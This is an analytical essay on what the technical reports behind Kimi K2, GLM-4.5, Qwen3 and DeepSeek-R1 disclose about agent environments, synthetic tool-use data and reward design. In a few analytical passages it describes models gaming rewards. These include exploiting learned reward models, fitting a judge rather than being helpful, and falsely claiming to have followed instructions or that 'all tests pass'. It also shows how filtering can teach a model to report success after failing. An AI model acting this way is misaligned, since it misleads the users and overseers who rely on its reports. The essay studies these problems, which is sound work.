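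A competent engineer could build working environments from the description in *Kimi K2*, but two groups could follow it faithfully and produce very different training sets. One might keep only well-tested Python projects and get a few thousand reliable tasks, while the other might accept tests written by a model and get ten times as many tasks with a less reliable reward. If their agents then performed differently, neither group could tell whose training set was closer to Moonshot's.

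### The agent frameworks used in training

The teams disclose the format of tool calls in more detail than any other part of the link between model and environment. *Kimi K2* prints the complete template in an appendix. K2 receives its list of tools in TypeScript, which makes the descriptions much shorter than JSON does, and it can make several calls in one turn. The team also trained it on some JSON examples so that outside frameworks would work without changes. When K2 is in use, a separate program blocks any token that would break the format. The GLM-4.5 Team published code for its template.

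A template covers only the format of the messages. The agent framework also determines which tools are available, what instructions the model gets, how much of a long error message it receives, and what happens when the history exceeds its context window. Neither team names the agent frameworks it used in training. The GLM-4.5 Team says it used several, each suited to a particular kind of task, partly so that training would resemble later use. These frameworks all sent their records in a common format to a shared pool, from which the training program drew. Zhipu has published the RL framework on which it built this system, but an outside group would still have to guess which agent frameworks to connect to it.

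Both teams disclose more about testing than about training. For SWE-bench Verified, the GLM-4.5 Team used version 0.34.0 of OpenHands, a public agent framework, allowed at most 100 steps per bug, and cut older history to fit within 128,000 tokens. The team also gives the settings that control randomness in the model's output and, for a customer-service test, prints the full instructions to the model that played the user. Other groups can repeat these tests closely, but they have no such information about the training.

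K2 scores five points higher on Terminal Bench in Moonshot's in-house framework than in a public one. This may be because K2 was trained in the in-house framework, but the gap could also arise because that framework is better designed. If training explains the gap, anyone who runs K2 in a public framework gets a somewhat weaker agent than the one Moonshot trained.

### Task counts and benchmark overlap

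None of the developers gives the number of tasks in its agent environments, although they report counts for other training data. The GLM-4.5 Team reports about 5,000 prompts for one part of its general RL, sorted into 139 narrow categories. DeepSeek reports 66,000 pairs of answers for training the reward model that judges helpfulness. Readers can also estimate the number of questions used to train R1-Zero. The run had 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 332,800 in total, which *DeepSeek-R1* equates to 1.6 passes over the data. This implies a set of about 208,000 questions.

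Nobody can make the same estimate for K2's or GLM-4.5's software tasks, because neither team gives the number of steps or tasks per step for that training. Moonshot says it collected a "vast amount" of pull requests and issues, but even a precise figure would be of limited use, because many of them may not have survived processing. An outside group needs the number of working tasks and the number of repositories they came from. Ten thousand tasks from 20 projects would teach an agent a lot about those projects, but probably less about repairing unfamiliar code than the same number from 5,000 projects.

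The list of repositories would also help show whether the training tasks overlap with the tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 items made from GitHub issues, and both teams also used GitHub issues for training. Suppose 50 of those items were in a model's training set, and the model learned to solve them all. If it would otherwise have solved 60 per cent of them, the overlap would add 20 solved items, or four points on the benchmark. By their developers' own figures, K2 leads GLM-4.5 by only 1.6 points, 65.8 per cent to 64.2, so even a smaller overlap in one model's training set could determine which model scores higher.

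Removing the exact test items is fairly easy, since each has a public identifier. Deciding what to do about other bugs from the same repositories is harder. Training on them doesn't reveal the answers, but it familiarizes the agent with the layout and coding conventions of the projects it will be tested on. A strict developer would exclude those repositories. GLM-4.5's mid-training is another possible source of overlap, because it paired issues with the changes that resolved them, so any test item in that data would have included its solution.

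The Kimi Team claims "rigorous decontamination procedures" for one coding benchmark, Aider-Polyglot, without describing them, and makes no such claim for SWE-bench. The GLM-4.5 Team doesn't mention removing test items from its GitHub tasks. It warns that a model may overfit familiar benchmarks, so it had people test GLM-4.5 on 52 new programming tasks, and it published the task descriptions and the records of every attempt. GLM-4.5 beat K2 on 53.9 per cent of these tasks and lost on 28.8 per cent, although K2 was slightly ahead on SWE-bench Verified. These results suggest that a small lead on a public benchmark means little, but they don't show that overlap between training data and test items inflated K2's score, because the new tasks are few and come from GLM-4.5's own developer.

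| | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of agent tasks | GitHub | GitHub, knowledge graphs, web pages, MCP servers, AgentGym | Not given |
| Number of agent tasks | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Repositories | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Where the tools ran | Kubernetes, over 10,000 sandboxes at once | Docker on a distributed system, capacity not given | Real execution, no details |
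| Rule for discarding broken tasks | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Removal of benchmark overlap from agent tasks | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Agent frameworks in training | Not named | Several, not named | Not named |

The K2 and GLM-4.5 reports reach the "described" level of the four levels of disclosure for their software environments, while the Qwen3 report does little more than name its own. Outsiders can obtain only one of the environment sets, AgentGym, a public resource that Zhipu adopted.

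### Agent training in GLM-5

Zhipu gave agent training a more prominent place in GLM-5 than in GLM-4.5. For the earlier model, it trained separate experts for reasoning, agent work and general chat, then distilled them into one model. The GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026) instead describes training a single model with RL, first for reasoning, then for agent work, and finally for general abilities. Distillation between the stages keeps the model from losing what it learned earlier. The order matters for replication because a model that already reasons well will succeed at more of its first agent tasks and so have more to learn from.

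The team also increased agent training before RL. Mid-training extends the model's maximum input to 200,000 tokens, up from 128,000 for GLM-4.5, with an emphasis on long records of agent work. For RL, the team more fully separated the part of the system that runs the environments from the part that updates the model, so agents can keep working during updates.

GLM-5 was also tested on much longer tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. GLM-5 finished with $4,432. A simulation like this has all the parts of an environment, including a state that carries over, so one bad order can affect sales for months. It is also easier to reset than a live website or an old repository, so simulated businesses are an obvious candidate for training as well as testing.

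## Synthetic tool-use data and the models that wrote it

Agents need examples of tool use to imitate, but very few exist. *Kimi K2* describes multi-step reasoning, long-term planning and tool use as "rare in natural data". For the calendar bug, GitHub keeps the report of the crash and the change that fixed it, but not the files the programmer opened, the searches that led nowhere or the first repair that broke something else. Joining reports to fixes, as Zhipu did in GLM-4.5's mid-training, therefore leaves out the steps in between. Even less is available outside programming. Airlines, for example, don't publish what their staff typed into the booking system because the records are full of passengers' details. They also wouldn't contain tool calls in the format a model has to write.

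Moonshot and Zhipu filled the gap with trajectories that language models produced. Both describe how they did it, and neither has released the results.

### One task through Kimi K2's pipeline

The Kimi Team says real environments are hard to build in large numbers because of cost, complexity, privacy and access, so it built a pipeline to simulate them. The pipeline collects tools, generates agents and tasks, and records the agents at work. To see how much of this the team disclosed, suppose an office assistant has to move a meeting.

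The assistant needs tools for reading calendars, moving events and sending messages. The team took the specifications of more than 3,000 real MCP tools from GitHub, including some for managing calendars. It then generated over 20,000 more by starting with broad categories, such as financial trading and robot control, dividing them into particular applications, and writing tools for each application. About seven in eight tools in the collection are therefore invented. Each invented tool has an interface, a description and an account of how it behaves, but apparently no working program.

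To show how varied the tools are, the team plots them on a map that places similar ones close together. The map has 17 categories of invented tools, one labelled "unknown". Tools that cover different subjects can still be badly designed. The team publishes neither the list of tools nor the prompts that generated them. It also doesn't report how often each category appears in the training data, so a reader can't tell whether a typical example concerns share trading or smart lights.

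The next step creates the assistant, or "agent", which in this pipeline is a set of instructions combined with a selection of tools. One underlying model can therefore act as many agents, and the team made thousands. The one in our example might have instructions to keep its messages short and never write to anyone outside the company, plus a dozen tools, most of them irrelevant to meetings. Picking the right tool from fifty is much harder than picking it from three, but the team doesn't give a typical number of tools or explain how it chose the combinations.

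The pipeline then generates a task for this agent: "Move Thursday's planning meeting to the first time on Friday when all three of us are free, and tell the others." The task comes with a rubric, which the team says sets out the success criteria, the expected pattern of tool use and some checkpoints. For this task, the rubric might require the assistant to read all three calendars before changing anything, move the meeting to 14:00 on Friday, and message both colleagues.

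Writing the rubric along with the task fixes the standard in advance, but a model can still invent a task that the available tools can't complete. If the assistant can't read the colleagues' calendars, an honest attempt will fail, while one that makes up their availability might satisfy a careless judge. The team doesn't mention checking whether tasks are solvable. It prints its rubrics for ordinary conversation in an appendix but gives no example of a tool-use rubric.

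As the assistant works, a language model plays the user, with a persona that has its own preferences and way of talking. This user might be curt and mention only when asked that the meeting mustn't run past 15:00. When the assistant calls a tool to read a calendar, the tool simulator generates the reply. Its replies have to stay consistent, so the team's simulator updates a stored state after each call. Once the assistant has moved the meeting, a second look at the calendar should show the new time.

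The simulator also adds controlled randomness. For example, a message might reach one colleague but not the other, and a good assistant would notice and resend it. Such examples of recovery are valuable because a model trained only on smooth runs has no examples of what to do when a tool fails. The team doesn't give the failure rate, which strongly affects how many of these examples the pipeline yields. If a trajectory has ten calls and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing, about 40 per cent of trajectories contain at least one failure. At a 20 per cent chance, 89 per cent do.

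The report also doesn't name the model behind the simulator or explain how the simulator stores state. An ordinary database would keep the calendars consistent, but someone would have to write code connecting it to each of the 20,000 invented tools. A language model that keeps the state as text can imitate any tool from its description, but it may drop an event partway through. The report calls the simulator "functionally equivalent to a world model", meaning that it predicts how actions change their surroundings. That sounds more like a language model, but a group could use either method and claim to have followed the description.

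Finally, an LLM judge checks each trajectory against the rubric, and the team keeps only those that meet the criteria for training. This is a form of rejection sampling, in which a developer generates many attempts and discards those that fail. The team doesn't disclose the judge's identity or instructions, the number of attempts per task, or the share that the judge rejected.

Because simulated tools never match real ones exactly, the team ran some attempts, mainly at programming tasks, in real sandboxes. The team says the whole pipeline let it generate "tens of thousands" of training examples. It isn't clear whether that figure includes the attempts in real sandboxes, or what share of them involved programming.

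On the four-level scale of disclosure, the pipeline is described but not specified. A competent group could build something similar, though it would have to write every prompt itself. It could also consult the earlier work the team cites, especially ACEBench, a tool-use benchmark whose method of generating data inspired the pipeline.

### GLM-4.5's four steps

Zhipu's pipeline has nearly the same structure. *GLM-4.5* divides it into collecting tools, generating tasks, and generating and filtering trajectories. Zhipu collected existing agent frameworks, real tool interfaces and MCP servers, and tools that language models built and simulated. Some of GLM-4.5's trajectories may therefore show a model working inside software that people use, whereas the Kimi Team describes agents it assembled for the purpose.

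The GLM-4.5 Team generated tasks in two ways. For a mature framework, it had a language model identify what the software could do and write suitable requests. Scattered tools provide less information to work from, so the team first selected a representative subset and then had a model write tasks for it. Some tasks needed one tool call and others several. What the report calls "existing LLMs" attempted the tasks, and for some of the longer ones another model played a user, which turned a single request into a conversation. Several judge agents then assessed whether each attempt had succeeded, and the team kept only the successful ones.

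This account is less detailed than Moonshot's overall, but more detailed on filtering. It doesn't give the number of tools, agents or tasks, mention rubrics, or specify whether the simulated tools kept any state. When the team sampled training examples from its own expert models, it removed repetitive, very short and cut-off responses. For tool use, it also checked that calls followed the required format and that the trajectory reached the expected final state. A check on the final state can be stricter than a judge's reading of the record. In the meeting example, a program could check the calendar to see whether the event was at 14:00, even if the assistant convincingly claimed to have moved it.

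The team also tried discarding the half of its prompts that had produced the shortest responses, treating length as a sign of difficulty. Scores in mathematics and science rose by 2 to 4 per cent despite training on half as much data. Generating four responses to each of the remaining prompts added another 1 to 2 per cent. The team reports no such test for tool use, where length may be a poorer guide because an agent can also take many steps without making progress. But if the choice of examples matters this much for agents too, a group that matched Moonshot's "tens of thousands" with easier tasks could end up with a much weaker model.

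Zhipu also used "large-scale" synthetic trajectories in the last stage of mid-training, but doesn't say how many or whether the four-step pipeline produced them. This makes it hard to compare GLM-4.5's data with K2's. Moonshot's figure covers examples for supervised fine-tuning, and Moonshot mentions no agent trajectories in K2's pre-training. GLM-4.5 may have been trained on far more agent behaviour than K2, most of it in mid-training, which a comparison of fine-tuning sets would miss.

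The most reusable part of Zhipu's data work is its published function-call template. In the printed example, a user asks about the next day's weather in Beijing and Shanghai, and the model writes two calls, each with the tool's name followed by the name and value of every input between tags. K2's template puts the inputs in JSON instead. A short program can convert existing trajectories from one format to the other. The templates help people run the models and fine-tune them further, but they hardly reduce the work of producing trajectories.

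The agent trajectories that Zhipu did release come from testing GLM-4.5 after training, on its 52-task programming evaluation CC-Bench. Researchers can use them to study how the model approaches programming tasks, but not to learn which tasks it was trained on or what the judges discarded. A group could fine-tune a model on these trajectories, but 52 tasks is very few, and the group could no longer use them as a fair test.

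### What filtering does to a training set

Neither team gives its rejection rate, which affects the cost of generating the data. To keep 30,000 trajectories, a developer needs 100,000 attempts if its agents pass 30 per cent of the time, and 600,000 if they pass 5 per cent of the time. A small group planning to copy K2's pipeline can't tell which of these figures is closer to Moonshot's.

Filtering also changes the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent attempts easy and hard tasks equally often, and succeeds in 90% of its attempts at the easy ones and 10% of its attempts at the hard ones. Easy tasks will then make up 90% of the surviving trajectories. The developer can correct this by running nine times as many attempts at the hard tasks, but only if it has measured the pass rates. The Kimi Team generated tasks "from simple to complex", but a reader can't tell how complex the tasks were in the trajectories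 the judge kept.

The same problem affects the simulator's randomness, which was supposed to produce examples of the agent recovering from tool failures. A tool failure makes an attempt more likely to go wrong, and the judge removes attempts that go wrong. Unless the agent is already good at recovering, these examples are therefore among the most likely to be removed.

The judge also makes mistakes. Suppose the agent completes 20 of every 100 attempts, and the judge accepts 95 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures. The developer keeps 19 good trajectories and 8 bad ones, so about 30 per cent of the training examples are undetected failures. A model that imitates them may learn to report success when it has failed.

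Using several judges can help a lot. If two judges with those error rates both have to approve each trajectory, about 18 good ones and fewer than one bad one survive, and the share of bad examples falls to about 4 per cent. This assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if both are the same model with slightly different instructions. The GLM-4.5 Team doesn't disclose whether its judges were different models or whether they all had to agree.

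Test suites avoid much of this for programming tasks. For the invented tools, there may be no outside standard, since one model wrote the task and rubric, another made up the tools' results and a third approved the outcome. If the simulator accepted a date in the wrong format, there would be no real calendar to reject it. An outside group could measure such errors by having people check a few hundred trajectories, but only Moonshot has them.

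### Tool data for Qwen3, V3 and R1

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't list tool use in the fine-tuning data it describes. The first fine-tuning set covered mathematics, code, logic and science, and was prepared with two earlier Alibaba models, both available to download. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct removed questions that were hard to check or that it could answer without long reasoning, and QwQ-32B wrote several candidate answers to each of the rest. The Qwen Team then applied six filters to the answers to remove guesswork, excessive repetition and other problems. It doesn't give the set's size but recommends keeping it as small as possible to leave more room for improvement in RL.

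A later fine-tuning set mixed examples with and without long reasoning. The Qwen3 Technical Report lists its subjects as coding, mathematics, instruction following, translation, creative writing, question answering and role-playing. The report first mentions tool use in the RL stage that followed. Qwen3 may have learned to call tools entirely through RL, but it would have needed to produce some correct calls at the start for RL to reinforce. It would be surprising if its earlier data contained no tool calls, and the list of subjects may be incomplete.

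DeepSeek gives exact or nearly exact sizes for data that seems to contain no tool use. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a fine-tuning set of 1.5 million examples. For each reasoning field, DeepSeek trained an expert model using answers from an internal R1 model, then used the expert model to write the final examples, aiming to keep R1's accuracy without its long-windedness. DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the examples for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and people checked them.

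*DeepSeek-R1* reports 804,745 examples in R1's main fine-tuning set and gives the number of examples, their average length and their average number of conversational rounds for each field. The 211,129 code examples include program repair and web development as well as competition problems. They average 1.1 rounds, so nearly all consist of one request and one answer. The researchers note that this may limit R1 in longer conversations. The low average also means that few of the code examples can be agent trajectories in which each tool result begins a new round.

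R1's RL data included tasks closer to agent work, in which the model had to fix bugs from GitHub. DeepSeek collected about 8,000 of these bugs, each with a report, the faulty code and failing tests. But R1 received the code in the prompt and wrote a fix without tools to search the repository or test the fix. For later versions, DeepSeek proposed rejection sampling on software engineering data, a method Moonshot used for K2 a few months later.

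| | Examples for supervised fine-tuning | Tool-use examples among them | Models that wrote the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.5 million | None mentioned | Experts trained with an internal R1 model; DeepSeek-V2.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 804,745, after a first set of thousands | None mentioned | R1-Zero, an intermediate R1 and DeepSeek-V3 |
| Qwen3 | Not given | None mentioned | QwQ-32B and an intermediate Qwen3; others not named |
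| Kimi K2 | Total not given | "Tens of thousands" | K1.5 and unnamed in-house experts; not stated separately for tool use |
| GLM-4.5 | "Millions" | Included, number not given | GLM-4.5's own experts; "existing LLMs" for tool use |

The sizes are hard to compare because an example can be a single short answer or a record of a hundred tool calls. If Moonshot generated 50,000 tool-use examples, they would be only about 3 per cent of the examples in a set the size of V3's, but could be a much larger share of the tokens.

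The DeepSeek-R1 paper shows how much a developer can disclose about its training data without releasing a dataset. It names the model used at almost every step, prints several of the prompts, including the one that asked for a clean solution, and reproduces complete training examples. R1-Zero drafted the early examples, the researchers kept those with correct and readable answers, and V3 then tidied the language. Another group could start from these instructions to produce similar reasoning data, but none of the five reports gives comparable detail for tool use.

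Moonshot's tests on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, give only a rough idea of how much the synthetic tool data improved K2, because there is no direct comparison.

| τ²-bench score | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 update) | Qwen3-235B, long reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 70.6 | 69.1 | 57.0 |
| Airline | 56.5 | 39.0 | 26.5 |
| Telecoms | 65.8 | 32.5 | 22.1 |

V3 almost matches K2 on retail tasks, although DeepSeek describes no tool-use data for the original V3. It falls far behind on telecom tasks, where the simulated user also has tools and the agent has to coordinate with the user. Apparently a general model can manage simpler service work, but something K2 had helps with the harder kind. Moonshot's pipeline is an obvious candidate, since it produced this sort of conversation. But K2 also had a different base model and different RL, and the March update of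 V3 may have had training that the December report doesn't cover. Only retraining K2 without the tool-use examples would show whether they made the difference.

### The identity of the generating models

A model that imitates a trajectory can learn the habits of the model that wrote it, including bad ones such as giving up easily. An outside group that copies Moonshot's pipeline but uses a weaker model to write the trajectories may get poor results because of that model, not the pipeline. It would help the group to know which model Moonshot used.

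*Kimi K2* only partly identifies the models that wrote its synthetic data. The team used its previous model, K1.5, and other in-house expert models to write candidate responses "for various tasks". The paper introduces the tool-use pipeline in the next sentence but doesn't state whether the same models played the agents. It also doesn't name the models that invented the tools, acted as users, simulated the replies or judged the results.

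The "existing LLMs" in GLM-4.5 could be Zhipu's own earlier models, another company's open-weight model or a commercial service. Even the team's final dataset might not show which. After a round of RL, the team replaced the original fine-tuning responses with new ones from the RL-trained model, trained on those, and then resumed RL. This would gradually remove the original models' text from the data, although that text could still influence the final model's behaviour.

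Qwen3 and R1 look better on this point because their developers name most of the models involved, and every model they name is their own. Outsiders can't inspect the examples, though, so they still have to take the developers' word for it.

### Allegations of distillation from American models

There is now a public dispute over which models wrote the synthetic training data. Press reports in January 2025 said OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models. Anthropic has since similarly accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot. Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, but they also have information about their customers' activity that outsiders lack.

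DeepSeek's researchers responded during R1's peer review at *Nature*, telling reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to *Scientific American*. *DeepSeek-R1* contains a narrower denial. The researchers acknowledge that V3's web data included answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they did not intentionally add synthetic data from OpenAI during the final phase of pre-training, when all the material came from ordinary web crawling. This statement doesn't cover fine-tuning. For the fine-tuning data, the evidence is the researchers' description of the process, which names only DeepSeek models.

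R1-Zero improved without any supervised fine-tuning, which offers some support for DeepSeek's position because it shows that the method didn't need a set of copied solutions. OpenAI's models could still have contributed indirectly through those web pages. The result also has little bearing on agents, since R1-Zero couldn't use tools.

The Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 technical reports do not support an accusation that the developers used competitors' models to produce tool-use data, but they do not rule it out either. Moonshot's reference to in-house experts, taken at face value, suggests that its own models wrote the responses. That could be true even if a competitor's model invented the tasks, simulated the tools or judged the attempts. The phrase "existing LLMs" could refer to almost any model. This vagueness is not a sign of guilt, because both teams are equally vague about harmless details such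 as the number of tools per agent.

Other kinds of evidence are also limited. An American developer's logs might show that someone collected millions of responses, and perhaps who, but not whether those responses were used to train a particular model. Similarity between two models' writing is even weaker evidence, because both may have been trained on the same web pages, including pages that one of them wrote. The training data would be much better evidence, but none of the four developers has published it.

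## How success was scored

In supervised fine-tuning, a wrongly scored trajectory only adds one bad example or removes one good one. It does more damage in reinforcement learning (RL), because the model's next attempts build on whatever scored well. Two groups with the same base model and environments could therefore train quite different agents if only one gave credit for incomplete repairs.

The reports describe several kinds of score, which are easiest to tell apart on the crash in the calendar library.

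| Kind of score | In the calendar task | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 if the finished repair passes the tests | R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 |
| Step reward | 1 if the agent's next tool call is the right one | GLM-4.5 |
| Format reward or penalty | 0 for the whole attempt if a tool call is malformed | R1 (for its reasoning tags), Qwen3, GLM-4.5 |
| Judge score | A general language model reads the agent's explanation and grades it | Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 |
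| Learned reward model | A model trained specially for scoring gives the explanation a number | R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 |

A score can belong to more than one row. For example, an LLM judge's verdict on whether an agent finished its task is also an outcome reward.

### Exact matching of tool calls

*GLM-4.5* has the most precise account of agent rewards in the five reports. In step-wise training, where the model continues from a correct history, the reward for its next call is:

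> Reward = 1 if FormatCorrect(aₜ) and Match(aₜ, aₜ*), otherwise 0

Here aₜ is the call the model makes at step t, and the starred version is the call the team marked as correct. The team explains "Match" only as exact agreement between the two calls, including the name, parameters and every field.

This leaves some scores undetermined, as the weather example in the team's function-call template shows. The tool takes a city and a date. If the marked call gives the city first and the model's call gives the date first, a weather service would return the same forecast for both. The model would score 1 if the reward program reads each call into named values and compares those, but 0 if it compares the calls as text.

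Suppose the model makes eight correct calls and puts the date first in four of them. With text comparison the average reward is 0.5, and training makes those four correct calls less likely. The model would pick up the annotator's habit of putting the city first, which is harmless, but other mismatches are harder to dismiss:

- The tool's definition makes the date optional. For a question about today's weather, a call with today's date and a call with no date are both sensible, but they don't match.
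- The definition asks for the city's name in Chinese, while the model in the printed example writes "Beijing" in Latin letters. If an annotator had followed the definition, the team's own example would score 0.
- The printed example has two calls in one turn, while the formula compares one call with one marked call. If the model asks about Shanghai before Beijing, a program that pairs the calls by position would mark both wrong.

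Free text causes the most trouble. An office assistant could tell colleagues about a moved meeting in hundreds of acceptable ways, but its message would almost never match the annotator's wording. When all attempts score 0, the model learns nothing from that step. The team limits the method to tasks with "clear tool invocation procedures", which probably excludes most tools that take free text. The formula also has no term for replies to the user, which are sometimes the correct next move.

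The strict reward takes little compute to calculate, persuasive wording can't raise it, and the team says it also teaches the model to keep to the format. The undefined "Match" is a fairly small obstacle to replication. A programmer could write both versions in an afternoon and compare them, but would need annotated calls to test them on, and Zhipu hasn't published its own.

### Rewards for whole tasks

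In end-to-end training, the model carries out the whole task before it gets a score:

> Reward = 1 if FormatCorrect(a₁, …, aₙ) and TaskCompleted(I, o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ), otherwise 0

I is the task, the a's are the model's calls, and the o's are the responses from a tool or a simulated user. An attempt scores 0 if any call is malformed, so long tasks are a poor way to learn the format. If a model malforms 1 per cent of its calls, about 40 per cent of its 50-call attempts will score 0 however well it handles the task. If it malforms 0.1 per cent, about 5 per cent will.

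The other condition matters most, and the team says least about it. Either predefined rules in the environment or an LLM judge determines whether the task is complete. The two methods could easily disagree about an assistant that moved the wrong meeting and reported success. The team specifies the formula, which is the same for both methods, but only describes this condition and doesn't say which tasks used which method.

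For web search, the GLM-4.5 Team used a simpler reward, scoring the entire attempt by the accuracy of the final answer. A model that remembers the answer from pre-training or guesses it gets the same reward as one that finds the evidence, which is one reason to make search questions obscure. The team also doesn't explain how it compared answers with the reference. A strict comparison would reject a surname if the reference had the full name.

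For coding agents, the team "primarily" used tasks with tests, which implies another source of reward that they don't name. In both search and coding, a malformed tool call immediately ends the attempt with a score of 0.

Scoring with tests also requires deciding whether to give partial credit. For example, the calendar library might have 20 tests, one of which fails because of the bug.

| What the agent does | All-or-nothing reward | Share of tests passed |
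|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | 0.95 |
| Repairs the bug | 1 | 1 |
| Repairs the bug but breaks two other tests | 0 | 0.90 |

With partial credit, doing nothing scores higher than a clumsy but real repair, and a perfect repair scores only 0.05 more than doing nothing. *DeepSeek-R1* sets the goal of its GitHub repair problems as passing all the tests, which suggests all-or-nothing scoring. *Kimi K2* mentions "test suite pass rates" as a measure of success in the sandboxes that produced its fine-tuning data. Neither *Kimi K2* nor *GLM-4.5* gives a scoring rule for RL, so a group that copied the environments perfectly would still have to guess the rule.

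The GLM-4.5 Team says that automatic checking gives its agents "dense, reliable rewards", but each search or coding attempt gets only one number, at the end. In RL, "dense" normally means that the model gets feedback often during an attempt. If an agent wastes 30 steps and then fixes the bug in the next ten, all 40 steps share the credit. Rewarding each useful step would be more informative, but someone would have to decide which steps were useful. The step-wise formula can score each step only because an annotator has already written down the correct tool call.

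### Rules and learned rewards in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's researchers combined accuracy and format differently. For R1-Zero, and for the reasoning problems in R1's training, they added the two:

> Reward = accuracy reward + format reward

R1-Zero's reward is the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward is 0 or 1, and the format reward checks that the model has put its reasoning between the designated tags. If the format reward is also 0 or 1, a wrong answer in the right format scores 1, the same as a right answer in the wrong format. Under GLM-4.5's rule, both would score 0. Adding the rewards is better suited to training from a base model with no fine-tuning, as with R1-Zero, because the model can be rewarded for its format before it solves any problems.

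The researchers chose the problems to suit the scoring. They left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check, and made all the science questions multiple-choice. For reasoning tasks, they did not use neural reward models to score either final answers or individual steps. In their experience, models learn to exploit such rewards during large-scale training, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing and complicates the process.

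R1 has another rule-based reward, intended to stop it from switching languages while it reasons:

> Language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

If 900 of 1,000 words are in the right language, the model gets a reward of 0.9. The researchers found that this reward slightly lowered performance, but they kept it because people find the output easier to read.

DeepSeek trained a reward model to score answers to general requests, because rules can't measure qualities such as whether an essay is helpful. It built on the V3 pipeline, with a similar mix of prompts and preference pairs. To make each pair, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 compare two candidate answers to a request four times, randomly swapping their order because the model may favour whichever comes first. They averaged the four results, kept only pairs with a difference above 1, and balanced the lengths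 of the winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to prefer long ones.

DeepSeek trained the reward model on 66,000 pairs in a single pass, with batches of 256 and a learning rate of 0.000006. The model has the same architecture as R1, plus an extra output that produces a score. It scores helpfulness from R1's final summary alone, so that preferences about style interfere less with the reasoning. A separate model scores safety.

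DeepSeek also publishes the instructions it gave V3 as a judge. V3 had to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, correct any mistakes, and choose one of five verdicts, ranging from the first candidate being "significantly better" to the second being "significantly better". An outside group could reproduce most of this but would still need to know the score assigned to each verdict. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "significantly better" as 2, a pair that gets "slightly better" four times averages exactly 1 and fails the threshold. On a scale where "slightly better" counts as more than 1, the same pair would pass, and the reward model would train on many more pairs of similar quality.

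In the second RL stage, DeepSeek adds the reasoning, general and language rewards together. It also doesn't give the range of the learned reward, so readers can't tell how much each reward counts. The language reward can't exceed 1, so it matters a lot next to an accuracy reward of 0 or 1, but it would hardly count next to a learned reward that ranged from −10 to 10.

R1's scores suggest that the learned reward had a large effect, though it may not have been wholly good. Between the last fine-tuned version and the final model, the score on ArenaHard, a test in which a language model compares answers, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The score on the 2024 mathematics competition rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to make its preference pairs, so R1 was trained towards a standard much like the test's. Some of the gain is probably real helpfulness and some a better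 fit to that kind of judge, but the scores don't show how much comes from each.

### Qwen3's three types of reward

In Qwen3's general RL stage, the one that included agent training, the Qwen Team wrote separate scoring criteria for each kind of task and used three types of reward. Rules checked things such as format and whether the response followed some instructions. Where a reference answer existed, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an earlier Alibaba model, scored the response against it, so that a correct answer in an unexpected form wouldn't fail. For open-ended requests, the team trained a reward model on human preferences.

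Naming the judge is useful because anyone can download Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. But a judge's behaviour also depends on its instructions, which the team doesn't print. DeepSeek's paper shows why the wording matters. When V3 checked reasoning answers for R1's fine-tuning data, its instructions defined "correct" as full agreement with the reference in both reasoning and conclusion, and "incorrect" as containing major errors. An answer with the right result and one small slip in the working fits neither definition, but V3 had to give it one of the two labels. Readers can spot this problem, and fix it in their own version, only because DeepSeek published the prompt.

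The Qwen3 Technical Report describes its general reward system reasonably well, but it doesn't say which of the three rewards scored the agent tasks. For agent builders, this is the more serious omission. The Qwen Team could have used rules to check the final state of a database, or Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare a final answer with a reference.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

The Kimi Team used rules and tests where it could. For complex instructions, a code interpreter checked requirements such as length, and an LLM judge assessed those that needed interpretation. The team also added a "hack-check layer" to detect false claims that an instruction was followed.

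Suppose a user asks for a summary of at most 100 words that covers three risks. The model writes 140 words on two risks and adds, "This summary covers all three risks in under 100 words." A word counter would detect the excess length, but a judge that doesn't check carefully might accept the claim about the risks. The hack-check is meant to catch such false claims. The team doesn't disclose which model runs it, what the penalty is, or how often it found anything. The team also presents the check as part of instruction following, so a reader can't tell whether it ever ran on agent tasks, where the equivalent would be a coding agent falsely claiming that "all tests pass".

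Another model scored faithfulness, which the team considers essential for agents that use tools over many turns. This judge checks each sentence of a response for factual claims unsupported by the material K2 was given. The team modelled it on the evaluation method of FACTS Grounding, a public benchmark. K2 then scored 88.5 on that benchmark, against 68.3 for DeepSeek-V3's March 2025 update. Training against a similar judge should raise the benchmark score, but K2 also led V3 by 92.6 to 83.4 on FaithJudge, a different measure, so the improvement doesn't seem limited to FACTS Grounding.

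For writing, advice and other requests with no checkable answer, K2 judged itself. The process, which the team calls a self-critique rubric reward, works as follows:

1. K2 writes several responses to a request.
2. K2, now acting as the critic, compares the responses in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
3. The ranking supplies the reward, and training makes the preferred responses more likely.
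4. Meanwhile, the team keeps updating the critic with K2's attempts at tasks that have verifiable answers.

The team first fine-tuned K2 on a mixture of public and in-house preference data to give the critic some initial ability to judge. In the fourth step, training can correct the critic when it prefers the wrong solution to a problem with a known answer, such as one in mathematics. The team expects the better judgement to carry over to tasks without a right answer, and wants the critic's standards to keep pace as the model improves.

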